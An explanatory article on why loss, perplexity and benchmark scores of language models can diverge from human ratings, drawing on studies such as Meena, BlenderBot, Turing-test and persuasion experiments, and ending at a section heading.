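# Why loss and benchmark scores can diverge from human judgements of AI quality

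## What do loss, benchmark scores and human ratings measure?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text by predicting it one piece at a time. Researchers judge a model in three main ways. They measure how well it predicts text that people have already written (cross-entropy loss), count how many questions it gets right on a fixed test (benchmark accuracy), and ask people what they think of its output (human ratings). The three often agree, but human ratings sometimes level off or fall while the automatic scores keep improving. Such cases are easy to misread because the three numbers measure different things and often come from different versions of the model.

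A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given some text, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. In *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook by Jurafsky and Martin (2026), a simplified model given "So long and thanks for" assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". To generate text, the program draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the process.

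In pretraining, a model trains on a very large corpus, mostly web text, and the training procedure adjusts it to give a higher probability to the token that came next. The resulting model predicts text well but is not yet a good assistant. Jurafsky and Martin describe post-training on examples of instructions with good responses, and then on pairs of responses that people have marked as accepted or rejected. Developers also use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) lists solving science problems and writing code among the things this stage teaches. Human preferences are therefore used both to train the model and to evaluate it afterwards.

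### Loss and perplexity

The loss on a single token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to it. If "all" really is the next word in the example above, the loss is −ln 0.44, or 0.82. Had the next word been "that", it would have been 2.53. Cross-entropy loss is the average over a whole text of n tokens:

loss = −(1/n) × Σ ln p(token i | all tokens before it)

Perplexity is the exponential of that average:

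perplexity = exp(loss)

If a model gives the three tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1, the individual losses are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.30. The mean loss is 1.46 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and the perplexity is about 4.3. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains perplexity as the geometric mean of the number of real choices at each step. Here the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 4.3 tokens every time. A perfect predictor has a perplexity of 1, and one that spreads its probability evenly over the vocabulary has a perplexity equal to the vocabulary's size. A single token that the model considers very unlikely can raise perplexity sharply. If the third probability had been 0.001 instead of 0.1, the perplexity would have been 20.

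Lower is better for both loss and perplexity, and the two always rank models in the same order. Pachocki (2026) treats them as equivalent in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, and some writers call the loss "log-perplexity".

Comparing models from different developers is harder, because each developer may split text into tokens differently. Suppose a second model splits the same three-token text into six tokens and gives the whole text the same probability, 0.0125. Its mean loss is then 0.73 and its perplexity about 2.1, although it predicts the text no better. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed that AI companies use perplexity as a shared yardstick. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objected that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token.

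The usual remedy is to divide by something that doesn't depend on the tokenizer. *Byte Language Models* (2026) gives the conversion to bits per byte, a byte being the basic unit in which computers store text:

bits per byte = (number of tokens / number of bytes) × loss / ln 2

If the text in the example is 12 bytes long, both models score 0.53. Scores still depend on the choice of text. *Byte Language Models* used 18,523 documents, including web pages, books, Reddit posts, computer code and Wikipedia articles.

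Evaluators compute loss on existing text, so the model writes nothing for people to judge. Published loss figures also usually describe the pretrained model. Kaplan points out that pretraining loss does not depend on the later reinforcement learning, which is why Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, complains that the measure is missing "at least half the picture". People who rate chatbots, by contrast, are nearly always rating a model after post-training.

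### Benchmark accuracy

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring them, and accuracy is the share of items a model gets right. Jurafsky and Martin describe MMLU, a widely used benchmark, as 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 areas, including medicine, law, mathematics and computer science.

Multiple choice is common because free answers are hard to mark by machine. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) call this the Key Problem in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*. The same correct answer can be worded in many ways, and the best automatic tools for recognising that two wordings mean the same thing are language models, the kind of system being tested. Most benchmarks therefore restrict the possible answers, though evaluators can also let software or another model do the grading, or pay people to do it.

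A benchmark score depends on how the evaluator defines a correct answer. Under one common rule, the model's answer is the option to which it gives the highest probability. Suppose the right answer is two tokens long, with a probability of 0.5 for each token, and a wrong answer is a single token with a probability of 0.3. The two tokens together have a probability of 0.25, so the model fails. If the evaluator averages over tokens to correct for length, the model passes. Under another rule, the model writes freely and the evaluator searches its output for an answer in the expected format. Biderman and colleagues warn that this can conflate the model's ability to follow the format with its knowledge of the answer.

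The wording of the prompt can also change a score a lot. In one set of tests, Mixtral-8x7B scored 56.7% on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, when the prompt was a fill-in-the-blank question, and 81.3% when it listed the options by letter, as MMLU does. The same change lowered GPT-NeoX-20B's score from 38.0% to 26.6%. These models are old, and current ones may well be less sensitive to wording. Still, an accuracy figure always describes a model together with a prompt and a scoring rule.

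A benchmark that checks answers against a key ignores nearly everything else about them. On a multiple-choice question, a correct letter earns the same credit whether the explanation beside it is clear or garbled, and a near miss usually earns no more than nonsense. Guessing gets about a quarter of four-option questions right. The score also doesn't reflect whether the model was tactful, rambled or noticed that the question was ambiguous. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) argue more broadly in *Chatbot Arena* that fixed questions with fixed answers fail to capture the flexible, back-and-forth way people use these systems. Scores also can't exceed 100%, so when the best models all score close to that, the benchmark no longer separates them, which evaluators call saturation.

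### Ways of asking people

"Human rating" covers several procedures, and they can give different results for the same models.

The simplest way to collect human ratings is with a rating scale. An annotator reads one output and scores it, typically from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), for overall quality or for a single property such as coherence. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of evaluation practice, cites a count in which 82 of 147 studies used such scales. It also relays long-standing complaints that raters find these scales unintuitive and agree poorly with each other, and that most of the usual statistics are unsuitable for data that has an order but no fixed intervals. Averaging the ratings assumes that the step from 1 to 2 is as big as the step from 4 to 5, and *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022) observes that researchers rarely state this assumption, let alone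 defend it.

In a pairwise comparison, an annotator sees two outputs and says which is better. *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings* (2020) argues that this is easier than rating each one on a scale, because the annotator doesn't have to hold a consistent standard from one item to the next. But the result is only relative. *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021), a study of computer-generated gestures, explains that comparisons can establish that people prefer one system to another, while a scale carries some information about how good each one is. An annotator comparing two terrible answers still picks a winner, which is one reason Chatbot Arena, a website where members of the public compare models, has a "both are bad" button.

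In a different test, people guess whether a person or a machine wrote a text. The model passes if they do no better than chance. This measures how closely the model's writing resembles a person's, so a model could pass by writing mediocre prose, as people often do, and could fail by showing more knowledge than a person would plausibly have.

Finally, researchers can measure what people manage to do with a model's output rather than their opinions of it. Saphra, Cho and colleagues favour this approach in *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) and give examples from machine translation, where researchers have counted the corrections a human translator had to make or tested whether readers of a translation could answer questions about the text. Such studies come closest to measuring usefulness, but they need careful design and remain uncommon.

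### How choices between two answers become a score

The best-known human rankings of chatbots now come from pairwise comparisons. On Chatbot Arena, a user types any prompt, two anonymous models respond, and the user votes for one or declares a tie. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Chiang and colleagues report that by January 2024, about 90,000 users had cast some 240,000 votes on more than 50 models.

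Fifty models make 1,225 possible pairs, and some models will meet stronger opponents than others. A raw win rate would reward a model for an easy draw. The standard solution is the Bradley-Terry model, which *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) traces to work by Zermelo in 1929 and by Bradley and Terry in 1952. It gives each competitor a single strength, π, and assumes that

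P(A beats B) = π_A / (π_A + π_B)

A model with strength 3 should therefore beat a model with strength 1 three times out of four. Analysts usually work with the logarithm of the strength and look for the values that make the actual votes most probable. This is equivalent to minimising a cross-entropy loss between predicted and actual votes.

To make the results look familiar, leaderboards rescale them to match Elo ratings, the system used in chess. On that scale the expected win rate of A over B is

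P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R is each model's score. *GenAI Arena* (2024) works the case of a model at 1200 against one at 1100, which should win about 64% of the time. The same formula gives the other rows below. The preference margin is the distance of the win rate from 50%.

| Score gap | Expected win rate | Preference margin (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51.4% | 1.4 |
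| 50 | 57.1% | 7.1 |
| 100 | 64.0% | 14.0 |
| 200 | 76.0% | 26.0 |
| 400 | 90.9% | 40.9 |

True Elo ratings change after every vote, by an amount that depends on how surprising the result was, so the order of the votes affects the final ratings. *MedArena* (2026), which collected clinicians' preferences among models, started every model at 1000 with an update factor of 4, so the winner of a first match between two newcomers gained 2 points. A Bradley-Terry fit uses all the votes at once. Chatbot Arena switched to this method because it gives better statistical estimates, though people still loosely call the result an Elo score.

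*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) notes that the fit assumes unbiased sampling of comparisons and a chain of matches connecting every model to every other. The statistical model also can't represent cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Yet Saphra and colleagues note that human rankings of machine translations often failed to produce a consistent order.

Only the gaps between scores matter, since adding 500 points to every model's score would change no prediction. A gap shows how often people choose one model over another, not how much better it is. A model could win 64% of the time because it is slightly better on most prompts, or because it always wins on 28% of them and ties on the rest, where voters choose at random.

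### Plateaus, reversals and lost correlation

Two measures can diverge when one plateaus while the other keeps improving. For example, human preference would plateau if a developer's successive models scored 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% on a benchmark, but voters comparing each new model with the one before it split almost evenly.

A reversal is a stronger disagreement, because the measures rank two models in opposite orders. For example, one model gets 85% on the test and another gets 80%, but people choose the second 55% of the time.

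The remaining form of divergence, a loss of correlation among models of similar strength, is easy to miss. Accuracy and human preference may correlate closely across thirty models of widely varying quality, yet accuracy may not help predict how voters rank the best ten. Noise can be part of the reason. A 20-point Elo gap means an expected win rate of 52.9% for the higher-rated model, and it takes roughly 1,200 votes between the two models for that lead over 50% to reach twice its standard error. So if accuracy and votes rank two similar models in opposite orders, the reversal is weak evidence of anything, but one that persists over many thousands of votes needs an explanation.

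Even a well-established divergence doesn't show which measure is wrong, because "quality" can mean several things. An answer can be correct, useful, well written or enjoyable to read without being all of these. Some evaluators ask about these qualities separately. In a public comparison of models that write Basque, reported in *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025), voters judged content and language separately, and were asked for an overall verdict only when neither had produced a clear winner. *Human-like Summarization Evaluation with ChatGPT* (2023) describes a narrower question, whether a sentence in a summary is faithful to the source document.

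Suppose two models answer a question about tax. The first answer is correct but hard to follow, and the second is clear and friendly but gives the wrong deadline. A benchmark that checks the deadline will score the first higher, while a voter who doesn't know the deadline may well prefer the second. In this case, the benchmark's ranking is better. But if both answers had given the right deadline, the benchmark would have scored them equally, and the voter would have had good reason to prefer the clearer one. Agreement or disagreement with voters therefore cannot show on its own whether a test has construct validity, meaning that it measures the quality it is meant to measure.

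## When do human ratings stop rising while automatic scores improve?

A developer can look for a plateau in human ratings by training several versions of one model, measuring the loss of each, and having people judge them all in the same way. Google did this in January 2020 with a chatbot called Meena and found that ratings kept improving as loss fell. Three months later, Facebook found that a larger chatbot with a lower loss did no better in human evaluations than a smaller one. Many later studies have compared human judgements with model size instead of loss, and have tested whether readers can recognise machine-written text or are persuaded by it. Those results are only indirect evidence, since a text can pass for human or persuade people without being good.

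### Two chatbots from 2020

Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, trained versions of the chatbot Meena that differed in architecture, number of layers and length of training. The best version had 2.6 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and was trained on 40 billion words of social media conversation. Crowd workers judged whether each reply made sense in context and, if so, whether it was specific to that context. For example, "That's nice" makes sense as a reply to "I love tennis", but it isn't specific because it would fit dozens of other remarks. A model's score was the average of the percentage of replies judged sensible and the percentage judged specific.

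The second question changed the ranking. The researchers wrote a trivial program that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok", and workers judged 70% of its replies sensible, compared with 62% for DialoGPT, a neural chatbot. On the score combining both questions, DialoGPT led by 51% to 35%.

Across the versions of Meena, perplexity accounted for 93% of the variation in scores from free conversation, and for 94% on a fixed set of 1,477 conversational prompts. The relationship was nearly linear. The version with the lowest perplexity, 10.2, scored 72%, while people chatting with each other scored 86%. Adiwardana and colleagues thought that lower perplexity might close the gap, but said it was unclear whether the trend would continue.

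Conditions favoured a close match between perplexity and human ratings. The versions of Meena shared their training data, vocabulary and method of choosing replies, so they differed little except in how well they predicted text. They also still made many mistakes that an ordinary reader could notice. The team raised Meena's score from 72% to 79%, half the distance to the human figure, without making the network better at predicting text. They did this by filtering its replies and adjusting how the program chose them.

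Facebook's chatbot, BlenderBot, did not follow this pattern. *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020) compares two versions that shared a vocabulary, one with 2.7 billion parameters and one with 9.4 billion. On Reddit conversations held back from training, the smaller model had a perplexity of 13.3 and the larger 12.2. The larger model still had the lower perplexity after both had trained further on conversations chosen to teach personality, knowledge and empathy. Crowd workers then chatted with each bot, and judges compared those conversations with published conversations between people and Meena.

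| | 2.7 billion parameters | 9.4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on Reddit text | 13.3 | 12.2 |
| Preferred to Meena as more human | 65% | 66% |
| Preferred to Meena as more engaging | 75% | 67% |
| Preferred to a human chat partner as more engaging | 49% | 45% |

Humanness ratings levelled off, and engagingness ratings appeared to fall. When judges compared the two versions directly, they found the smaller one more engaging 56% of the time.

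The evidence for a true reversal is weak, though. In its preliminary tests the team used about 140 judgements per pair of models. A 56% win would then lie only 1.4 standard errors from an even split, which happens by chance fairly often. The rows of the table don't provide much independent support either, because judges had only 100 conversations to read for each model. The results do show that these judges saw no gain from making the model three and a half times bigger, even though the bigger model had a lower perplexity.

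A much simpler change, setting a minimum reply length, had a large effect. With its ordinary method of choosing words, the 2.7-billion-parameter model wrote replies averaging 9.5 tokens and tied with Meena for engagingness. When the team required at least 20 tokens per reply, the same model won 75% of the comparisons, although its perplexity, which is measured on existing text, was unchanged.

BlenderBot also overused stock phrases such as "do you like" and "lot of fun", a fault the judges mostly missed. Extra training reduced this habit in the conversation logs, and the retrained model did well on humanness, beating Meena 70% of the time, but its engagingness scores didn't improve. The developers attribute this to judges reading short conversations one at a time, which gave them little chance to find the repetition boring. For the same reason, the developers rejected the conclusion that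 a 49% score against human partners meant they had nearly solved conversation.

### Telling machine text from human text

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, also from 2020, introduced OpenAI's GPT-3 in a range of sizes up to 175 billion parameters. Researchers asked people to say whether a person or a model had written news articles of about 200 words. The researchers also included deliberately bad articles from a control model to check that participants were paying attention.

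Accuracy in a test like this has a floor at 50%, the score for guessing. Suppose readers recognise a share d of the articles for what they are and guess on the rest. They are right about all of the first group and half of the second:

accuracy = d + (1 − d)/2 = 0.5 + d/2

The last column of the table applies this formula to the published figures.

| Model | Readers' accuracy | Articles recognised (d) |
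|---|---|---|
| Deliberately bad control | 86% | 72% |
| GPT-3, 1.3 billion parameters | 62% | 24% |
| GPT-3, 2.7 billion | 62% | 24% |
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 60% | 20% |
| GPT-3, 13 billion | 55% | 10% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 52% | 4% |

Up to this point, human judgement tracked model size quite well. Readers did worse on larger models' articles, even though they spent longer on them. But their accuracy on the largest model's articles was already down to 52% (95% interval 49% to 54%), where chance is 50%. A better model that removed the last few giveaways would lower this by only two percentage points, which is less than the uncertainty in the figure. It would take about 2,500 judgements for a two-point difference from chance to reach twice its standard error. Once readers were guessing, further improvements in the model's accuracy, reasoning or style wouldn't change their results. Readers'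 accuracy was also 52% on longer articles of about 500 words.

Readers' accuracy at identifying machine-written articles could in principle drop below 50%. A footnote in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* suggests that this might happen if a model consistently wrote more impressive articles than people do. It did happen with individual articles, including one about a split in the United Methodist Church that only 12% of readers identified correctly. But an excellent model wouldn't necessarily push accuracy below 50%, because readers who expect machines to write polished prose could become suspicious of good writing.

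Other kinds of writing gave the same result. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) asked 780 people to judge whether a human or a machine had written each of five texts, drawn from stories, news articles and recipes. People were right 57.9% of the time when the machine texts came from GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, and 49.9% of the time when they came from GPT-3. The drop was largest for stories, from 62% to 48%.

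Participants didn't seem to know that they were guessing. About half of those judging GPT-3 still chose "definitely" rather than "possibly", and agreement between them was close to zero. Their reasons concerned spelling, grammar and style about twice as often as content, and some took a feature as proof of a human author while others took the same feature as proof of a machine. The short training that Clark and colleagues tried raised accuracy to 55% at most, though more skilled readers might have kept the test useful for longer.

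In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) collected 2,318 judgements of news text from 1,054 people. The participants could not reliably tell human writing from that of any of six models, including ones with only 7 billion parameters. With fewer than 400 judgements per model, small differences could have gone unnoticed. Still, a test that a 7-billion-parameter model passes is of little use for measuring the progress of far larger ones.

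A conversation gives people more evidence than a finished text does. In the Turing test, as Alan Turing proposed it in 1950, a judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine at the same time and tries to tell which is the person. A simpler version has only one partner for the judge, who may be either. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), each participant talked to one partner for five minutes. Participants judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time and real people to be human 67% of the time.

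A year later the same researchers ran the test in Turing's original form, which is likely to be harder for a machine to pass. Results in this form are also not bounded at chance, because a machine can win more than half the time. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) analyses 1,023 games from a study of 284 students and online workers. Some models received only basic instructions and background information. Others were also told to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

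| System | Share of games in which judges took it for the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with the character | 73% |
| Llama-3.1-405B, with the character | 56% |
| Llama-3.1-405B, basic instructions | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, basic instructions | 36% |
| ELIZA, a rule-based program from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o, basic instructions | 21% |

Judges picked GPT-4.5 over the real person as the human in nearly three games out of four, but this is little evidence that the model was better in any other sense. Describing a character to GPT-4.5 doubled its score without changing its parameters. GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, a program that would fail almost any modern benchmark. Judges mostly explained their choices by citing linguistic style and the flow of the conversation, rather than knowledge or reasoning. Some took a mistake, or ignorance of something an AI should know, as a sign that they were talking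 to a person.

### Persuasion as models grow

Persuasion is an effect on people, not a rating of quality, and a false or one-sided message can be very persuasive. It is useful mainly because researchers have measured it across a much wider range of model sizes than the two BlenderBots cover. They usually ask people how much they agree with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, and compare those who received a persuasive message with a control group who didn't.

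In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 24 models on 25,982 American adults in spring 2024. Each participant in the AI group read one message of 150 to 250 words. All the openly available models had received the same post-training, which made the effect of size easier to isolate. A message from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.8 points, and each tenfold increase in parameters added about 2.9 points.

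Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, two of the best models of the time, were not significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B, and no model's messages significantly beat those written by human researchers. The best-fitting curve that the team tried levelled off. On that curve, compared with a model with 300 billion parameters, one with 3 trillion would gain less than one point and one with 30 trillion only 1.25 points.

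This plateau is against model size rather than loss. Loss improves by smaller and smaller amounts as a model grows, so anything that depends on it should also show diminishing returns to size. Persuasion would diverge from loss only if it flattened faster, and a curve with an upper limit fitted the data only moderately better than one without. Differences in how well models did the basic task may also explain the flattening. Hackenburg and colleagues scored each model on whether its messages were legible, on topic and on the assigned side of the argument. Models with poor scores persuaded nobody, and allowing for this score weakened the link between size and persuasion. Larger models may have gained mostly by doing the task properly, and the best models already had full marks, so they could not gain any more that way.

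In later experiments that replaced the single message with a conversation, persuasion kept rising with scale. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models about a political issue. Each tenfold increase in pretraining computation added 1.6 points to persuasion on average, or 1.8 among models with identical post-training. Conversation was also more persuasive than a 200-word message, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5.

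Among models that had been through their developers' own post-training, however, the link with scale disappeared. The estimate was 0.3 points per tenfold increase in scale, with an interval from −1.2 to 1.9. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.8 points, while GPT-4.5, with roughly five times as much pretraining computation, moved it by 10.5. An August 2024 version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size as the March 2025 one, moved it by only 8.6. Ratings of commercial models can therefore appear to plateau against size or loss because the smaller model had better post-training.

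*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest contest so far between AI and skilled human persuaders, which the AI won. The 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, could choose the topics and prepare in advance, but AI still moved opinion 4.6 points further. Compared with conversations unrelated to giving, AI increased charitable donations by about three times as much as professional canvassers did. In a follow-up a median of ten months later, AI's effect on attitudes had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

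The AI's lead depended on how much and how quickly it wrote. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held it to roughly human length and speed, its advantage over debaters who had practised against it fell from 4.1 points to zero. This fits the earlier finding that no model beat human writers with single messages, since a short format leaves a stronger model little room to do better.

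The extra persuasion isn't evidence of extra quality. The number of checkable claims an AI or human persuader made predicted its persuasive effect very well, and the number of accurate claims predicted it less well. In the 2025 experiments, the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Participants rated the slower, terser AI 12 points lower than the unrestricted one for the strength of its arguments, but 7.5 points higher for seeming human. If the study had recorded only one of these ratings, it could have reported either an improvement or a decline.

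### When benchmarks flatten first

The automatic score can also be the one that stops moving. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 text benchmarks and found that 29 had high or very high saturation. They measured this by comparing the best model on a benchmark with the fifth best:

saturation index = exp(−(gap in scores / standard error of the gap)²)

The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the uncertainty and close to 0 when the gap is large. A value of 0.7 or more counts as high.

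The count of 29 depends heavily on how the uncertainty is estimated. Akhtar and colleagues replace the number of questions with its square root so that a few enormous benchmarks don't dominate the analysis. They would therefore treat a benchmark of 10,000 questions as if it had 100. If the best model scores 92% on it and the fifth best 90%, the standard error of the gap is 4 points and the index is 0.78, so the benchmark counts as highly saturated. With the full 10,000 questions, the standard error is 0.4 points, the gap is nearly five times the standard error, and the index is practically zero. When the researchers used the full number of questions for every benchmark, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band, out of five. The order of the benchmarks changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.92, so the ranking by saturation is more reliable than the count of saturated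 benchmarks.

Models' scores may bunch together because the models have mastered a task or because they are all stuck at the same low level. Akhtar and colleagues call the second case stagnation and say the two are often hard to tell apart. Bunching was more common on older benchmarks and on those with fewer questions. Keeping the test questions private made no visible difference, though only four of the 60 benchmarks had private questions.

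None of this shows that people can still distinguish models on a saturated benchmark, because the study didn't include human preferences. In the autumn of 2026, Huang, Wang and colleagues ran an experiment that allows a more direct comparison, reported in *RSI Arena* (2026). They gave ten AI models the same pretrained model and six days each to turn it into an assistant. They then tested the resulting assistants on 20 benchmarks and in blind pairwise comparisons by the public. To combine the benchmark scores, they measured how far each assistant's score had moved from the pretrained model's towards that of Nvidia's own assistant version of the same model, and took the median over 12 capability benchmarks.

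At this stage, benchmark progress and human ratings had a rank correlation of 0.73, though with only ten assistants the data are compatible with anything from about 0.2 to 0.9. Scores in competition mathematics matched human ratings poorly. The assistant with the best score on AIME 2026, a set of 30 contest problems, ranked eighth of ten in human votes.

The developers then received the votes and conversations involving their own assistants, along with three more days for training. In human ratings adjusted for length and formatting, eight of the ten assistants closed some of the gap to Nvidia's version. The median gain was 28 Elo points, enough to raise a 50% win rate to 54%. The median gain in benchmark scores was only 2% of the gap to Nvidia's version.

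The two sets of changes had a correlation of −0.19. Huang and colleagues describe them as unrelated, but a sample of ten assistants is too small to rule out a moderate relationship in either direction. The best assistant had closed a median of 76% of the gap after the first stage, so most had room to improve, and this wasn't saturation in the usual sense. The second round of training changed things that voters noticed but the benchmarks largely didn't measure.

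Two of the assistants show how differently the measures can change. One rose from 207 points behind Nvidia's version to 35 behind, which raised its expected win rate from 23% to 45%. Over the same period, its typical answer grew from 61 tokens to 508. The statistical adjustment removes the average appeal of longer answers, but an answer eight times as long may also contain more useful content. Another assistant lost 18 points of benchmark progress, mostly because many of its answers no longer ended in the format the scoring software could read.

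### How strong is the direct evidence?

The evidence that human ratings plateau as loss falls is weaker than it may seem. Meena and BlenderBot provide the most direct comparisons, but both date from 2020, before today's elaborate post-training. Their results also conflict. Meena's ratings tracked perplexity closely across many versions, while BlenderBot's did not improve, though that result rests on two models and a modest number of judgements. *RSI Arena* is recent, but all its assistants come from one pretrained model, so it can't show how ratings change as pretraining loss falls.

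There is better evidence that particular tests stop detecting improvement. In 2020, readers did no better than chance at telling model-written news from human-written news, and in 2024 the largest models wrote short political messages that were little more persuasive than those of smaller models. Researchers found further gains in persuasion when they tested longer conversations. In a 2025 study, they gave identical post-training to models ranging from 0.5 to 405 billion parameters, and the models' persuasive effect kept rising with scale. A similar experiment with published losses, and enough blind votes to distinguish neighbouring models, would show whether people's preferences rise in the same way.

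## Why can a lower loss fail to give better text?

BlenderBot's larger version had a lower loss than the smaller one, but judges liked it no better. This can happen even when judges are careful, because loss measures how well a model predicts text that people wrote, while judges rate text that the model wrote. A lower loss therefore does not guarantee better output.

### A good predictor can be a terrible writer

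Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015) show in *A note on the evaluation of generative models* that a model can have an excellent loss and still produce almost nothing but noise. They write about images and credit the idea to an earlier paper by van den Oord and Dambre, but the argument applies equally to text.

Take a good language model, p, and a useless one, q, which picks tokens at random. Now build a third model, m, which uses p to write 1% of its documents and q to write the other 99%. The probability that m gives to a document x is

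m(x) = 0.01 × p(x) + 0.99 × q(x)

The last term can't be negative, so m(x) is at least 0.01 × p(x). Taking negative logarithms turns this into a limit on the total loss over the document:

−ln m(x) ≤ −ln p(x) + ln 100

Although 99 of every 100 documents that m generates are noise, its loss on a document is at most 4.61 nats (the natural logarithm of 100) higher than p's, however long the document is. Over 1,000 tokens, that is 0.0046 nats per token. The two versions of BlenderBot differed by about 0.086 nats per token, nearly nineteen times as much.

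The noise barely raises the loss because loss depends only on the probability that a model gives to real text. At 3 nats per token, a good model gives a real 1,000-token document a probability of about e^−3000, and making that 100 times smaller adds only about 4.6 nats to a total of 3,000. In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2021) describe this as putting recall before precision, because training makes good text probable but can leave bad text probable too.

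A model can also write well and have a high loss. Suppose a program stores a million good essays and prints one at random. Its output is always good, but it gives zero probability to any text it hasn't stored, so its loss on new text is infinite. If it instead draws 1% of its documents from p, its loss is within 4.61 nats per document of p's, and at least 99% of its output is still good essays. This program and the noisy model m could have almost the same loss.

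A prompt partly fixes the noisy model. Theis and colleagues point out that such a mixture can still work well when part of the data is given, because that part shows which component fits. Suppose p has a loss of 3 nats per token on ordinary text, while q, which chooses evenly among 50,000 tokens, has a loss of 10.8. After one token of a sensible prompt, the probability that p is the source rises from 1% to about 96%, and after two it exceeds 99.99%. The model m would therefore continue almost any prompt sensibly. But another model could process the prompt correctly and still reply with noise 99 times out of 100, and its loss would also be at most 4.61 nats per reply higher than p's.

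Nobody is likely to train such a model by accident, but a more realistic model might have a small chance of choosing an unsuitable token at each step. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) blame incoherent output on an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of tokens that are individually improbable but together receive too much probability. If 1% of the probability at every step goes to unsuitable tokens, the loss rises by only about 0.01 nats per token, but a 200-token passage has an 87% chance of containing at least one, which can make the rest of the passage incoherent.

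### Loss counts predictions that readers don't care about

Loss gives every token in a text the same weight. In a news report, those tokens include a minister's middle name, the date format and the reporter's choice of "but" or "however". Suppose the accuracy of a 1,000-token report depends on 20 of its tokens. If a model's probability for each of those rises from 0.5 to 0.95, its total loss falls by 12.8 nats. If the model instead learns reporters' habits of phrasing and improves by 0.05 nats on every token, its total loss falls by 50 nats. The second improvement lowers the loss almost four times as much, though readers would probably care more about the first.

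People are poor at the task that loss measures. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, paid 60 people to guess each next token in passages of web text, showing them the correct token after each guess. Across 18,530 guesses, they were right 29% of the time, while GPT-3 scored 56% on the same data. Even GPT-Neo-125M, a model more than a thousand times smaller than GPT-3, scored higher than every player. Practice didn't seem to help much. The seven people who made more than 500 guesses, which took about five hours, scored between 26% and 32%.

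Part of the gap may come from the way models divide text, since players had to guess tokens that were sometimes fragments of words. When the researchers counted only whole-word tokens, the gap shrank considerably.

The game also recorded only a player's top guess, whereas loss depends on the probability given to the correct token. Nobody can write down probabilities for 50,000 possible tokens, so Shlegeris and colleagues estimated human perplexity indirectly. They showed 54 people passages with two candidates for the next token, the real one and one generated by the smallest version of GPT-2, and asked how likely each candidate was to be real. The estimated human perplexity was worse than the small GPT-2's. The estimate is rough, since it was based on 120 passages and people could choose from only 11 levels of confidence. Some players also found the scoring confusing, and people who are bad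 at stating probabilities would do badly even if they had a good sense of what came next.

Yet people write more coherent text than GPT-2 does. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs to find only one reasonable continuation, while a predictor must give suitable probabilities to all the plausible ones. These include continuations that a dull or careless writer would choose, so some of the knowledge that improves prediction does not help a writer.

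Research on reading gives some support to the idea that models are learning a skill people don't have. People read unexpected words more slowly, so a model's probabilities can help predict how long they spend on each word. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, a 2025 paper, reports that as models get better at predicting words, their probabilities at first match reading times more closely, but beyond a certain point match them less closely. This suggests that further reductions in loss come partly from patterns that human readers don't use, though it doesn't show whether the better predictors write better or worse.

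A model can also learn how people write without learning what they think. In *Where Do Test-Time Scaling and Training Fall Short in Individual Stance Prediction?* (2026), researchers trained a model on real comments, each labeled with the position it took. Loss on comments held back from training fell from 4.35 to 2.51, but the model identified the right position 19.5% of the time, down from 27.8% before training. A comment has far more tokens than its label, so the loss could fall a long way without the model getting better at predicting the label. Accuracy fell partly because the trained model more often answered "other" or failed to produce a usable label.

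### The most probable text is not the best text

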